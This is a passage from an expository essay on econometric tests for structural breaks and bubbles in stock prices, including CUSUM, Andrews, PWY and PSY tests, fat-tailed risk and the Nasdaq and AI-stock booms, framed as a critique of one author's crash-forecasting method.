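Here $S$ comes from the single fit, $S_1$ and $S_2$ come from the two separate fits, $k$ is the number of coefficients, and $n$ is the number of observations. With 100 observations, two coefficients, $S = 110$ and $S_1 + S_2 = 100$, the statistic is 4.8. This exceeds the 5 percent critical value of about 3.1, so the analyst concludes that the coefficients changed.

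That conclusion is valid only if the date came from outside the data, such as the day of a new trading rule. Someone who picks the most suspicious date on a chart will find too many breaks. Donald Andrews's 1993 version of the test calculates the statistic for every date in the middle of the sample, takes the largest, and compares it with a higher critical value. For two coefficients, that value is about 5.9 when the search leaves out 15 percent of the sample at each end, so a statistic of 4.8 would no longer be significant.

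In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method compares the possible sets of dates and keeps the set with the smallest total squared error. It then tests whether one more break would improve the fit more than chance would. Each segment must have a minimum length because the method estimates a full set of coefficients from it.

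The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, needs no list of candidate dates. For a sample of $T$ observations it works as follows:

1. Fit the autoregression to the first few observations and forecast the next one.
2. Scale the error down slightly to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients, add the new observation to the sample, and repeat to the end.
3. Keep a running total of these errors, divided by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{T}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation.
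4. Conclude that there was a break if the total, ignoring its sign, ever exceeds $0.947\,(1 + 2t/T)$, where $t$ is the current observation. This gives a 5 percent chance of a false finding.

While the coefficients are constant, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a location shift, the errors have the same sign and their total drifts away from zero, but it takes time to reach the limit. With 200 observations, the raw total must exceed about 13 standard deviations near the start of the sample and 40 at the end. If the mean falls to −2 at observation 180, the remaining errors average about −1 and add up to only about −20.

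In *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung (2020) simulated almost this situation. Their AR(1) also had a coefficient of 0.5 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moved from 0 to 1.6. They compared the usual tests with a backward CUSUM, which sums the errors starting from the latest one so that noise from the stable years doesn't obscure the recent errors.

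| Break after observation (of 200) | CUSUM detects | Andrews's test detects | Backward CUSUM detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5% | 36.1% | 24.3% |
| 80 | 66.9% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| 120 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 180 | 6.6% | 34.7% | 49.8% |

The ordinary CUSUM detected a break 20 observations from the end 6.6 percent of the time, barely above its false positive rate of 5.3 percent. Even the best method missed half of these breaks. The ordinary CUSUM can also miss a coefficient change that leaves the mean unchanged, although such changes do less harm to forecasts.

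Tests that estimate coefficients on both sides of a break typically set aside the last 5 to 15 percent of the sample, according to *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013). With twenty years of monthly data, these tests can't detect a new break in the last one to three years.

Running a test again each month doesn't solve the problem, because every repetition adds another chance of a false finding. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that someone who repeats an ordinary test for long enough is certain to detect a break that never happened. They designed monitoring tests whose thresholds account for the repetition. To measure how quickly such tests react, Otto and Breitung started from 200 stable observations and monitored the same AR(1) for another 200 periods, with the shift halfway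 through. The standard CUSUM took 48 periods on average to signal the shift, and their backward version took 26. In daily data, 26 periods is about five weeks, but in monthly data it is more than two years.

By the third period, in contrast, the no-change forecast's average error had fallen by three quarters, without any need to detect a break. That may be why Eklund and colleagues found little benefit in monitoring. They tested a strategy of watching for a break and then gradually switching to a model that used only the newer data. It improved forecasts only slightly on simulated data and a large number of British and American economic series, and they preferred methods that always give old data less weight.

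### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all the data from before a break can be a mistake, because older data reduce noise even though they add bias.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a series that is just a mean plus noise. Suppose there are $v_2$ observations after the break, the analyst keeps $v_1$ from before it, and the mean moved by $\delta$ standard deviations of the noise. The expected squared error of the estimated mean, as a fraction of the noise variance, is

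$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2}$$

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. Their sum is smallest when $v_1 = v_2/(2v_2\delta^2 - 1)$. If the denominator is zero or negative, the analyst should keep all the old data.

With ten new observations and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it is best to keep 40 old observations, which cuts the expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.06. If the shift is half a standard deviation, it is best to keep two or three, and the error falls only to 0.09. If the shift is two standard deviations, it is best to keep none.

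Pesaran and Timmermann also find that data from before a break are more useful if the noise increases at the break. After a crash, volatility is high, so the new observations alone give imprecise estimates of the coefficients. Adding data from the calmer period before the crash might improve those estimates, provided the coefficients didn't change much.

In practice, forecasters don't know the size of the shift and are often unsure of its date. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the estimation window that would have given the best recent forecasts, or averaging the forecasts from many windows. They also advise that a window contain at least two or three times as many observations as the model has coefficients. Averaging performed best in some of Eklund and colleagues' comparisons, and it lost little accuracy when there had been no break.

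### Return forecasts break often

There is fairly strong evidence that these relationships shift in stock markets. *Structural Breaks and Predictive Regression Models of Aggregate U.S. Stock Returns* (Rapach and Wohar, 2006) uses Andrews's test, among others, to look for breaks in the relationships between quarterly American stock returns after the Second World War and eight financial variables that earlier researchers had found useful for forecasting returns. For the S&P 500, it reports strong evidence of breaks in five of the eight relationships and some evidence in the other three. If no relationship had changed, eight tests at the 5 percent level would give 0.4 false positives on average.

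The result was weaker for an index that gives every company the same weight, where four of the eight showed some evidence of a break. Rapach and Wohar also found that how well the variables predicted returns could differ markedly before and after a break. *Break Risk* cites similar findings by Paye and Timmermann, and mentions that other researchers have used breaks shared by several countries to identify when world stock markets became integrated.

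In *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011) found several breaks in models that forecast returns from the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate. When they allowed for future breaks, the uncertainty was large enough that investors who planned to hold shares for longer could be better off holding fewer of them.

These models forecast returns from other variables, so they are closer to one equation of a VAR than to a pure autoregression. They still support Yukalov's criticism of constant parameters. But a relationship can break without a crash, for example when interest rates stop helping to predict returns. And a test that dates the break years later can't warn anyone in time.

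### Why policy and beliefs move the coefficients

The best-known explanation of why estimated relationships don't last is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy. When policy changes, behaviour changes with it, and so do the coefficients that summarised the old behaviour.

Suppose a government subsidy raises a company's annual dividend by £1 a share, and such increases usually fade by half each year. Investors who require a return of 5 percent will pay an extra 0.5/(1.05 − 0.5), or £0.91, for the share. Then the government promises longer-lasting support, so that the increase fades by only a tenth each year. Investors will now pay an extra 0.9/(1.05 − 0.9), or £6. Although they still value shares the same way, deviations of the price from its mean now carry over from year to year at a rate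 of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so an autoregression fitted to the old prices has the wrong coefficient. If investors believe the promise, the price jumps on the day of the announcement, before any dividends change.

Lucas was mainly concerned with economists who used such equations to predict the effects of a new policy. How much a new policy harms forecasts depends on how it affects the mean. In the dividend example, the long-run average price is the same under both policies, so after the initial jump the old equation's errors would again average zero. But Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) write in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* that most policy changes involve location shifts, which are changes in the long-run mean.

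Many economists responded to Lucas by modelling expectations directly, usually assuming that people make the best forecasts their information allows. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that location shifts undermine this approach too. The best forecast today is an average over the outcomes that are likely today, so if the mean shifts unexpectedly tomorrow, that forecast is wrong for everyone, including the people in the model. Hendry and Mizon (2012) also note that structural models, which try to describe how the economy works, play a major role at most central banks, yet almost none forecast the financial crisis or the recession that followed.

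### Adapting to a break and foreseeing one

A forecaster can recover from a break without understanding it. Castle and colleagues fitted an AR(1) to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the largest fall on record, and used it to forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The equation described the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. They then had software search for sudden shifts and add a variable for each one it found. The new equation fitted the 2019 and 2020 data to within about 0.2 percent, but its forecasts were far worse.

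Castle and colleagues explain that an equation with one fixed mean can't fit two different levels, so the estimated coefficient moves towards one. The forecasts then stay near the latest value and follow the series to its new level, much as the no-change rule does. In the second equation, the added variables moved the mean but the coefficient stayed fixed, although the lockdown had probably changed both. Castle and colleagues therefore let the coefficient change on the same dates as the mean, which can greatly improve the forecasts after an induced shift. Estimates near one also call for caution, because an overlooked shift can look just like a unit root.

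Foreseeing a break is much harder. The forecaster needs evidence of its cause before it happens and a rough idea of the size of its effect. In March 2020, the news that Britain was going into lockdown came weeks before the GDP figures showed the damage. A forecaster could have lowered the April forecast by hand, though nothing in past GDP would have suggested doing so. Even then, the size of the fall was hard to judge because there had been no comparable lockdown. Clements and Hendry list political, legal, financial and technological changes among the causes of breaks, and observe that breaks are generally easier to understand afterwards.

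A nonlinear equation that uses only past prices also lacks information about outside causes. Clements and Hendry point out that whether a break in the parameters occurs depends partly on the model. For example, an autoregression breaks when its intercept falls, but if the analyst adds a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on the day of the fall, the larger equation has constant parameters throughout. It is still linear, and it would have forecast the shift if someone had known the date in advance.

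## Check what past prices can tell any model

Yukalov's last complaint about autoregressions is "garbage in, garbage out", a programmers' saying that means a correct calculation gives a bad answer if the data are bad. Yukalov takes the phrase from Woods but doesn't explain what makes past prices garbage. Woods's book, *Through the Money Labyrinth*, is an unlikely source of evidence on forecasting methods. Morley (1994) reviewed it, recommending it to ambitious novice investors and describing Woods as a retired broker.

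Past prices could be poor inputs because they are noisy, include too few crashes, or leave out whatever makes a market fragile. Yukalov probably means the first, since he warns earlier in the same section that raw market data may contain a lot of noise. But the other two problems are more serious for forecasting crashes.

### What averaging removes and what it hides

Yukalov distinguishes noise from outside the market, such as the effects of wars and disasters, from noise the market generates itself. His forecasting method begins by averaging the prices within each day or week.

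Averaging works well when noise is a temporary error around a steady value. If each day's price differs from that value by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the error in a 20-day average has a standard deviation of only about 0.22 percent.

But share prices behave more like a random walk, in which each day's shock stays in the price. The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk creates a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes in the averages, even though the daily changes are uncorrelated. If the price rises in late January, the January average includes only a few days at the higher price, while the February average includes a whole month of them. An autoregression fitted to changes in monthly averages would find a coefficient near 0.25 and appear to forecast the rise, but nobody could profit from it because the price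 has already gone up.

Averaging can also hide a crash. Suppose a price is 100, drops to 80 on a Wednesday and stays there. The weekly averages are 100, 88 and 80, so a one-day fall of 20 percent becomes two weekly declines of 12 and 9 percent. Yukalov acknowledged in 2001 that averaging neighbouring values inevitably loses some information. If wars and disasters count as noise, a perfect filter would also remove some of the causes of crashes.

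Noise makes it hard to tell whether a forecast is any good. Since the early 1980s, researchers have reported that models of financial prices generally can't beat a random walk. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (2026) shows that even a useful model would barely beat one on squared error. If forecasts and returns are both normally distributed around zero, a model that gets the direction right 55 percent of the time reduces the mean squared error by only 2.4 percent. At 52 percent the reduction is 0.4 percent, which a little estimation error can wipe out. Noisy prices can therefore contain some information even when a model doesn't beat a random walk on squared error.

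### Three crashes in a century

Johansen and Sornette (2002), in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, report that only three falls in a century of the Dow Jones index were too large to fit the distribution of the rest. They came at the outbreak of the First World War, in October 1929 and in October 1987.

Three crashes are too few to estimate precisely how often crashes happen. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, three in a century is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with anything from one every 11 years to one every 160 years. At a rate of three per century, a ten-year sample has a 74 percent chance of containing none. Switching from monthly to daily data gives about 20 times as many observations but doesn't increase the number of crashes in the sample.

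Using data from more countries helps somewhat. Johansen and Sornette found 31 such falls in the world's main stock indexes. But markets often crash together, as they did in 1987, so these falls provide much less information than 31 independent examples would.

The shortage of crashes affects estimates of risk as well as forecasts. Banks commonly use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability. *The Origin of Fat Tails* (2013) describes the simplest version, which uses a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of past returns. With a mean daily return of 0.03 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, losses should exceed 2.3 percent on one day in a hundred. If the standard deviation was only 0.5 percent during the sample, the estimate drops to 1.1 percent. If the standard deviation then returned to 1 percent, losses would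 exceed 1.1 percent on about one day in eight.

### Goldman Sachs and the 25-sigma days

In August 2007, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund was down 27 percent for the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often large losses would occur if losses were normally distributed. A loss of 5 standard deviations (5 sigma) would occur about once in 14,000 years, and a 7-sigma loss once in 3 billion years. A 25-sigma loss would occur about once in $10^{135}$ years, while the universe is only about $10^{10}$ years old.

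A loss that improbable is strong evidence against the model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Two of the fund's partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event. Suppose a risk manager gives the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the normal distribution the rest. A 10-sigma loss has a daily probability of about 2 in 10,000 under the t-distribution and 8 in $10^{24}$ under the normal. After one such loss, the odds favour the t-distribution by more than 20 trillion to one.

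Fat tails could explain one 25-sigma day, though Dowd and colleagues dismiss this defence on the grounds that the probability would still be absurdly small. Under the same t-distribution, such a day comes about once in 300 years. But two in a row, if they were independent, would come only about once in 20 million years, so fat tails can't explain several.

More likely, the estimated standard deviation was far too low. If the true figure was ten times the estimate, a "25-sigma" loss was really a 2.5-sigma loss, which even a normal distribution produces about every eight months.

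In the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's head of financial stability, blames banks' use of data from 1998 to 2007, when the economy and markets were unusually calm. The long-run standard deviation of British GDP growth was about four times as large as in that decade. Measured against the decade's share returns, October 1987 was a 6.5-sigma month, and the worst month of the South Sea crash of 1720 was a 12.7-sigma month. Haldane also calculated a simple value at risk (VaR) for several British banks from their share returns, and adding the first 18 months of the crisis raised it by almost 60 percent on average.

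*Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* helps explain why so few people noticed beforehand. RiskMetrics, a widely used method that assumes normal returns, works well at the 95 percent level but understates risk at higher confidence levels. A bank expects its losses to exceed a 95 percent limit on 12 or 13 trading days a year, so it can soon tell whether the limit is roughly right. It would need decades to check a limit that it expects its losses to exceed once every ten years.

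The same mistake recurred in the currency market. Switzerland pegged the franc to the euro from 2011 until January 2015, and according to the economist John Kay, some banks estimated the currency's volatility from its daily movements during the peg. *Fat-tailed statements*, in Business Standard, reports that when the peg ended, Viniar's successor at Goldman described the result as a move of more than 20 standard deviations. The peg had kept the franc calm, and past prices did not show when it would end.

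### What the price record leaves out

Two markets can have identical price histories and very different chances of a crash, most clearly when they differ in leverage, the use of borrowed money. Suppose investors in one market own their shares outright, while a fund in the other has bought £100 million of shares with £10 million of its own money. If prices fall by 5 percent, the outright owners don't have to sell. The fund now has shares worth £95 million and only £5 million of its own money. If its lender lets it hold shares worth at most ten times its own money, it must sell £45 million of them, which may push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

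Limits on short selling can conceal a similar danger. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If half the investors in a market think a share is worth £100, the other half think it is worth £60, and short selling is impossible, the pessimists stay out and the price is £100, the same as if everyone agreed on £100. But if the optimists suddenly need cash, the next buyers will offer only £60. *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (Song, Shu and Zhu, 2021) cites earlier research that found short selling and liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, both contributed to indicators of bubbles.

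Trading volume gives some idea of how far forced sales would move the price. Selling £45 million of shares is a minor event in a market that trades £1 billion a day, but it equals a day and a half of total trading in a market that trades £30 million a day.

A price index can miss large losses, as it did in August 2007. On 7 and 8 August, funds that used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short lost heavily, although the overall market barely moved. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) think that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on loans elsewhere. Many other funds held similar positions with borrowed money, so they lost too and sold in turn. On 10 August, prices largely reversed. According to *The Quants Explain Disaster* (The New York Times, 2007), Goldman's own report also blamed thin liquidity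 and the reduction of leverage rather than news about the companies.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they couldn't see the funds' records. They tested it by simulating a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. The strategy lost money in the same week. Its average profits had also declined for years, which would have pushed funds to borrow more to keep up their returns. Past prices therefore contained an indirect hint of growing leverage, but only for someone who knew which strategy to simulate, and they didn't show when the losses would come.

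A linear model such as a VAR can include missing variables like volume and borrowing alongside prices. The data are often the obstacle, because hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, although exchanges publish trading volume. Even good data on leverage would give only a rough warning. *Central Bank Stress Tests* shows that large banks' leverage rose in the run-up to 2008, while the banks appeared to be getting safer by risk measures based partly on their own models. Someone watching leverage would have been right to worry, but might have started worrying years before the crash.

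### Crashes from inside and outside the market

An endogenous crash builds up inside the market, for example through herding or borrowing, so earlier prices might show signs of it. An exogenous crash follows a shock from outside, so earlier prices will show signs of it only if some traders already know about the shock.

Johansen and Sornette classify abnormally large price falls by the price history before them. If prices had been rising at an accelerating rate, with ever faster oscillations, they call the crash endogenous. Otherwise they call it exogenous and look for a major piece of news. Of 49 such falls in shares, currencies, bonds and gold, they classify 25 as endogenous, including the crashes of 1929 and 2000, and 22 as exogenous, including the fall after Germany invaded France in May 1940. They tie the remaining two to Japan's long decline.

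This procedure can't show that internal causes usually leave a trace in prices, because it counts a crash as endogenous only if the trace is there. A collapse caused by hidden leverage in a flat market would count as exogenous. Many crashes also have both internal and external causes, as when bad news reaches investors who have borrowed heavily.

### What prices showed before March 2020

The World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The S&P 500 kept rising and reached a record on 19 February. That day, the daily autoregression described earlier would have forecast a small gain for the next day. By 23 March the index had fallen 33.9 percent from its record.

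Other prices already reflected the virus. In *Paper Spotlight*, a summary of their research on the crash, Wagner and Ramelli report that companies with international business, especially in China, underperformed at first. Comparing those companies with the rest of the market could have shown that investors were worried about China, but it would not have been enough to forecast that the whole market would fall by a third.

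The bond market gave a more ambiguous signal. On 18 February, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds fell below the rate on three-month bills, which often happens before a recession. But the ten-year rate had also been lower for much of mid-2019, and share prices rose strongly that year.

Song and colleagues argue that the American crash came from within the market and that the virus only triggered it. For each day, they fitted a curve of accelerating growth to 125 stretches of past prices and checked each fit. They treated the day as showing signs of a bubble if more than 5 percent of the fits passed.

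| Index | Fall in early 2020 (percent) | Highest share of fits that passed (percent) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (US) | 33.9 | 16.0 | Endogenous |
| DAX (Germany) | 38.8 | 8.0 | Endogenous |
| CSI 300 (China) | 16.1 | 8.8 | Endogenous |
| FTSE 100 (UK) | 33.0 | 0.8 | Exogenous |
| Nikkei (Japan) | 30.6 | 0.8 | Exogenous |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 21.5 | 2.4 | Exogenous |

The S&P indicator used only earlier prices and peaked on 19 February, the day the market set its record. That is impressive, but Song and colleagues published the result after the crash, and the indicator had already produced a cluster of signals between 12 December and 29 January. The classification is also hard to believe as an account of causes, because it places the cause of one crash outside the market and the other within it, even though London and New York fell by almost the same percentage over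 the same five weeks. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) goes further and traces the American crash to a bubble that began in September 2018, whereas Wagner and Ramelli call the virus "a truly exogenous shock".

No price from 2018 or 2019 could contain information about a virus that nobody had yet identified. High prices may well have made the American market more fragile, but without the virus there is little reason to expect a crash in those weeks. Warnings built from news text could at least have used the January reports from China.

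The recovery also depended on events outside the market. On 23 March, the Federal Reserve announced unlimited purchases of government bonds and mortgage securities. Song and colleagues found no price pattern that would have signalled the turn and classified it as exogenous in all ten markets they studied.

### Why a publicly known crash date wouldn't last

Suppose everyone knew that a share would fall from £100 to £80 on 1 June. Nobody would want to hold it overnight on 31 May, so the price would fall that day instead. But then nobody would want to hold it on 30 May either. By the same reasoning, the price would fall today. A reliable public forecast of a crash date would therefore cause the crash as soon as people believed it.

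This is an application of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information. Its weak form covers information in past prices. Yukalov rejects the hypothesis as unrealistic because investors differ in what they know and how well they reason. He is right that they differ, but the argument about a crash date holds even if some investors are irrational, as long as enough traders believe the forecast and have shares to sell or can sell short.

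The argument also doesn't rule out predictable crash risk. As in the Blanchard and Watson bubble, investors can know that a crash has become more likely and still hold the shares if the gains before it are large enough.

A fall in price can remain predictable if betting on it is expensive. A trader who sells short at £100 and expects £80 within a year has to provide collateral and pay to borrow the shares. If the price rises to £130 first, the trader has lost £30 a share and may have to close the position before the price falls.

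Uncertainty about timing can have the same effect, as Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in a theoretical model in 2003. Traders in their model discover one after another that a share is overpriced, but none of them knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold. Each trader holds the share for a while to profit from further gains, but tries to sell before the crash. The bubble can therefore keep growing even after all of them know about it. News can then lead them to sell at once, even if it hardly changes what the share is worth.

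The evidence suggests that returns are hard but not impossible to predict. *Elusive return predictability* finds that forecasting models do poorly most of the time, apart from short periods of modest success. One reason may be that when a rule works, traders copy it until it stops working. Rules that use only past prices are especially easy to copy because everyone has the data.

### Why a nonlinear model has the same problem

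A model that uses only past prices must give the same forecast for any two markets with the same price history, even if investors in one have borrowed far more. This is true of an autoregression, a neural network and Yukalov's method, whose inputs are averages of past prices. The small number of crashes is, if anything, a bigger problem for flexible models. An AR(1) has two coefficients to estimate, while the curve that Song and colleagues fit has seven parameters. Three crashes in a century are very few for checking whether either one gives useful warnings.

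A nonlinear model could do better than a linear one if prices follow a nonlinear pattern before crashes, but then past prices would contain useful information. If they contain none, Yukalov's nonlinear method can't forecast crashes from them either.

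## Test for explosive price growth while it is under way

Past prices may contain little information about when a crash will come, but they show how fast a price has been growing. An analyst can therefore estimate an autoregression's coefficient $\phi$ on recent data and check whether it is above one, which is easier than forecasting. Several bubble tests work this way. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that central banks around the world use the best-known one, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices. These tests define a bubble as explosive growth, whether or not the price is above fundamental value.

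Such a test does not predict when the crash will happen. An explosive root has no turning point, so the same estimate that indicates explosive growth also forecasts further gains.

### Bubbles that look stationary

In 1988 the economists Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman examined American share prices from 1871 to 1986 and concluded that the market had not had a bubble, as Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007) recount in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*. If prices had contained a lasting explosive component, their period-to-period changes would have been explosive too, but the changes looked stationary.

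In 1991, the economist George Evans showed in *Pitfalls in Testing For Explosive Bubbles in Asset Prices* that this reasoning fails if bubbles collapse and start again. He simulated bubbles that follow this rule:

$$B_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1+r)\,B_t\,u_{t+1} & \text{if } B_t \le \bar B \\ \left[\delta + \dfrac{1+r}{\pi}\,\theta_{t+1}\left(B_t - \dfrac{\delta}{1+r}\right)\right]u_{t+1} & \text{if } B_t > \bar B \end{cases}$$

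Here $r$ is the return investors require, $u$ is a positive random shock that averages 1, and $\theta$ equals 1 with probability $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. A bubble smaller than $\bar B$ grows steadily. Above that size it grows faster, but in any period it may collapse to about $\delta$ and start growing again. For example, with $r$ = 5 percent, $\pi$ = 0.85 and $\delta$ = 0.5, a bubble of size 2 has an 85 percent chance of growing to about 2.38 and a 15 percent chance of dropping to about 0.5. The average outcome is 2.1, a gain of 5 percent, so the expected path is explosive at every moment.

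A simpler bubble shows why standard tests miss explosive growth. Suppose it grows by 5 percent a period from 1 to 2.53, drops back to 1, and repeats this 20-period cycle four more times. An AR(1) fitted to all 100 changes has a coefficient of 0.71. Its t-statistic, the coefficient's difference from one divided by its standard error, is −4.1. This is below the standard test's 1 percent critical value of about −3.5, so an analyst would conclude that the series returns to its mean. Only five of the 100 changes are collapses, but they dominate the estimate because they are large and always follow the highest values.

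Evans concluded that periodically collapsing bubbles "are not detectable by using standard tests". But an analyst who fitted the same equation to just one of the rising stretches would get a coefficient of exactly 1.05, which indicates explosive growth.

### A test that looks for growth

The Dickey-Fuller regression, which economists normally use to test for a unit root, explains the change in a series by its last value:

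$$\Delta y_t = a + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \psi_i\, \Delta y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

With no extra lags, $\beta$ equals $\phi - 1$. The usual "left-tailed" test rejects a unit root in favour of a stationary series when the estimate of $\beta$ is far enough below zero. The bubble test uses the same regression but rejects a unit root in favour of explosive growth when the estimate is far enough above zero.

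The critical values are unusual because least squares tends to underestimate $\phi$ in a random walk. In a single large sample, a t-statistic above about −0.08 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The textbook chapter *Speculative asset price bubbles* explains why a random walk is the benchmark. If rents follow a random walk without drift and the interest rate is 5 percent, a house is worth 20 times its annual rent, so its fundamental price is also a random walk. A bubble on top of that price would grow by an average of 5 percent a year. Explosive price growth would therefore point to a bubble.

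This argument depends on how rents and interest rates behave. Phillips, Wu and Yu show that a changing discount rate, the rate at which investors mark down future income, can make the fundamental price itself temporarily explosive.

### Search for the explosive stretch

Phillips, Wu and Yu published their test in a journal in 2011, and economists call it PWY after their initials. It repeats the regression as the sample grows:

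1. Fit the regression to an initial stretch, such as the first tenth of the data, and calculate the t-statistic of $\beta$.
2. Add the next observation, fit the regression again, and continue to the end of the sample.
3. Take the largest t-statistic, called the supremum, and compare it with the largest ones from simulated random walks. With 400 observations and an initial stretch of a tenth, the 5 percent critical value is 1.50.
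4. To date a bubble, compare each period's own t-statistic with the critical value for a single regression. The bubble starts when the statistic first exceeds that value and ends when it drops back below, provided that the episode lasts longer than a set minimum.

Every regression in the PWY test starts at the first observation, so an old crash stays in the sample. After one bubble has burst, the estimated coefficient can stay below one even while a second bubble is growing. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) reports that, in very long samples, the test misses the second bubble if the first lasted longer and detects it late if the first was shorter. The delay equals the length of the first bubble, so if a four-year bubble followed a two-year one, the test would detect it two years late.

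Their own test, known as PSY, lets the start of the sample move as well. For each end date $r_2$, the analyst tries every start date $r_1$ that leaves at least a minimum window $r_0$, and keeps the largest t-statistic. The largest of those across all end dates is the test statistic for the whole sample:

$$\text{BSADF}(r_2) = \max_{r_1 \le r_2 - r_0} \text{ADF}_{r_1}^{r_2}, \qquad \text{GSADF} = \max_{r_2 \ge r_0} \text{BSADF}(r_2)$$

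The ADF terms are the t-statistics, and each date is a fraction of the full sample. The first formula dates bubbles, and the second tests whether there was one. With the 1,680 months from 1871 to 2010 and a minimum window of 36 months, the PSY test needs about 1.35 million regressions, compared with 1,645 for the PWY test. Its 5 percent critical value is also higher, at 2.21 instead of 1.50 in the earlier example, because the largest of more statistics tends to be larger by chance.

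Phillips and his co-authors ran both tests on the ratio of American share prices to dividends over those 140 years. The PSY test detected the boom and crash of the late 1920s, the post-war boom in 1954, October 1987, the dot-com bubble and the subprime crisis, along with short episodes such as the banking panic of 1907. The PWY test found only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis. The published article, *Testing for multiple bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015), reports the same contrast.

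That list includes the stock market crash of 1974, because a coefficient above one can also describe a price that is falling faster and faster. Someone who wants a warning may therefore get an alarm only after the crash has begun.

The dating rule also produces false alarms. In theory, analysts should use a stricter threshold as the sample grows, but most keep it at 5 percent. Each month without a bubble then has a 5 percent chance of an alarm, which comes to about 82 of the 1,645 months. Requiring alarms to last a minimum time removes the shortest ones. Phillips, Shi and Yu suggest a year as an example, and admit that any such limit is arbitrary.

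### Almost five years early

The PWY test's best-known result concerns the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares. Using data from 1973 on, Phillips and colleagues dated the start of its explosive growth to June 1995. Eighteen months later, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000.

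The test had therefore detected something real, and the regression behind the June 1995 date needed no later data. But anyone who acted on that signal would have sold 57 months before the peak, when the Nasdaq was below 1,000, and missed a fivefold gain. The crash didn't make the sale worthwhile either, because the index's lowest close afterwards, 1,114 in October 2002, was about the same as its June 1995 level after inflation.

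The 2007 version of the paper dates the end of the explosive growth to August 2001, when the Nasdaq had already lost almost two thirds of its value. Investors who waited for the test to stop signaling explosive growth before selling would have held their shares through most of the crash.

Later tests give different dates for the same boom. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, allow for changing volatility and find a slightly earlier start. Chen and colleagues ran the PSY test on the inflation-adjusted index from 1975 to 2005 and found one month of explosive growth, in May 1996, then no more until the last months before the peak.

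| Test of the 1990s Nasdaq | Start of main episode | End |
|---|---|---|
| PWY, 2007 version | June 1995 | August 2001 |
| Sarkar and Wells | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| PSY, run by Chen and colleagues | November 1999 | March 2000 |

An alarm in November 1999 would have been very useful, but a user in the 1990s could not have known that this version of the test would prove better timed than one that had been signaling a bubble since 1995. The result was also borderline, with a test statistic of 2.199 against a 5 percent critical value of 2.175. When Chen and colleagues extended the data to 2025, the critical value rose to 2.239, so the same statistic was no longer significant at that level and the May 1996 episode was no longer detected.

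### Bubble signals in AI stocks

The same tests now give conflicting results for the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) stocks. *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied the PSY test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. For the individual stocks, it first removed movements shared with the market and the industry, so that a general boom would not count as a bubble in each company.

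They found speculative episodes in the index and all seven stocks between January 2017 and December 2021. Nvidia and Microsoft had the longest episodes, while Nvidia's and Tesla's prices grew fastest. From December 2022 to January 2025, they again found bubbles in the index and in every stock except Apple. In most cases, the estimated coefficient was very close to one. Only Nvidia and Tesla showed what the researchers call mildly explosive growth, both in the earlier period.

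In a follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) see clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven stocks, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. They warn that index fund holders may be less diversified than they think. The warning is sensible because a few companies make up so much of the index, and it holds even if nobody can predict when a crash will come.

### Allow for changing volatility

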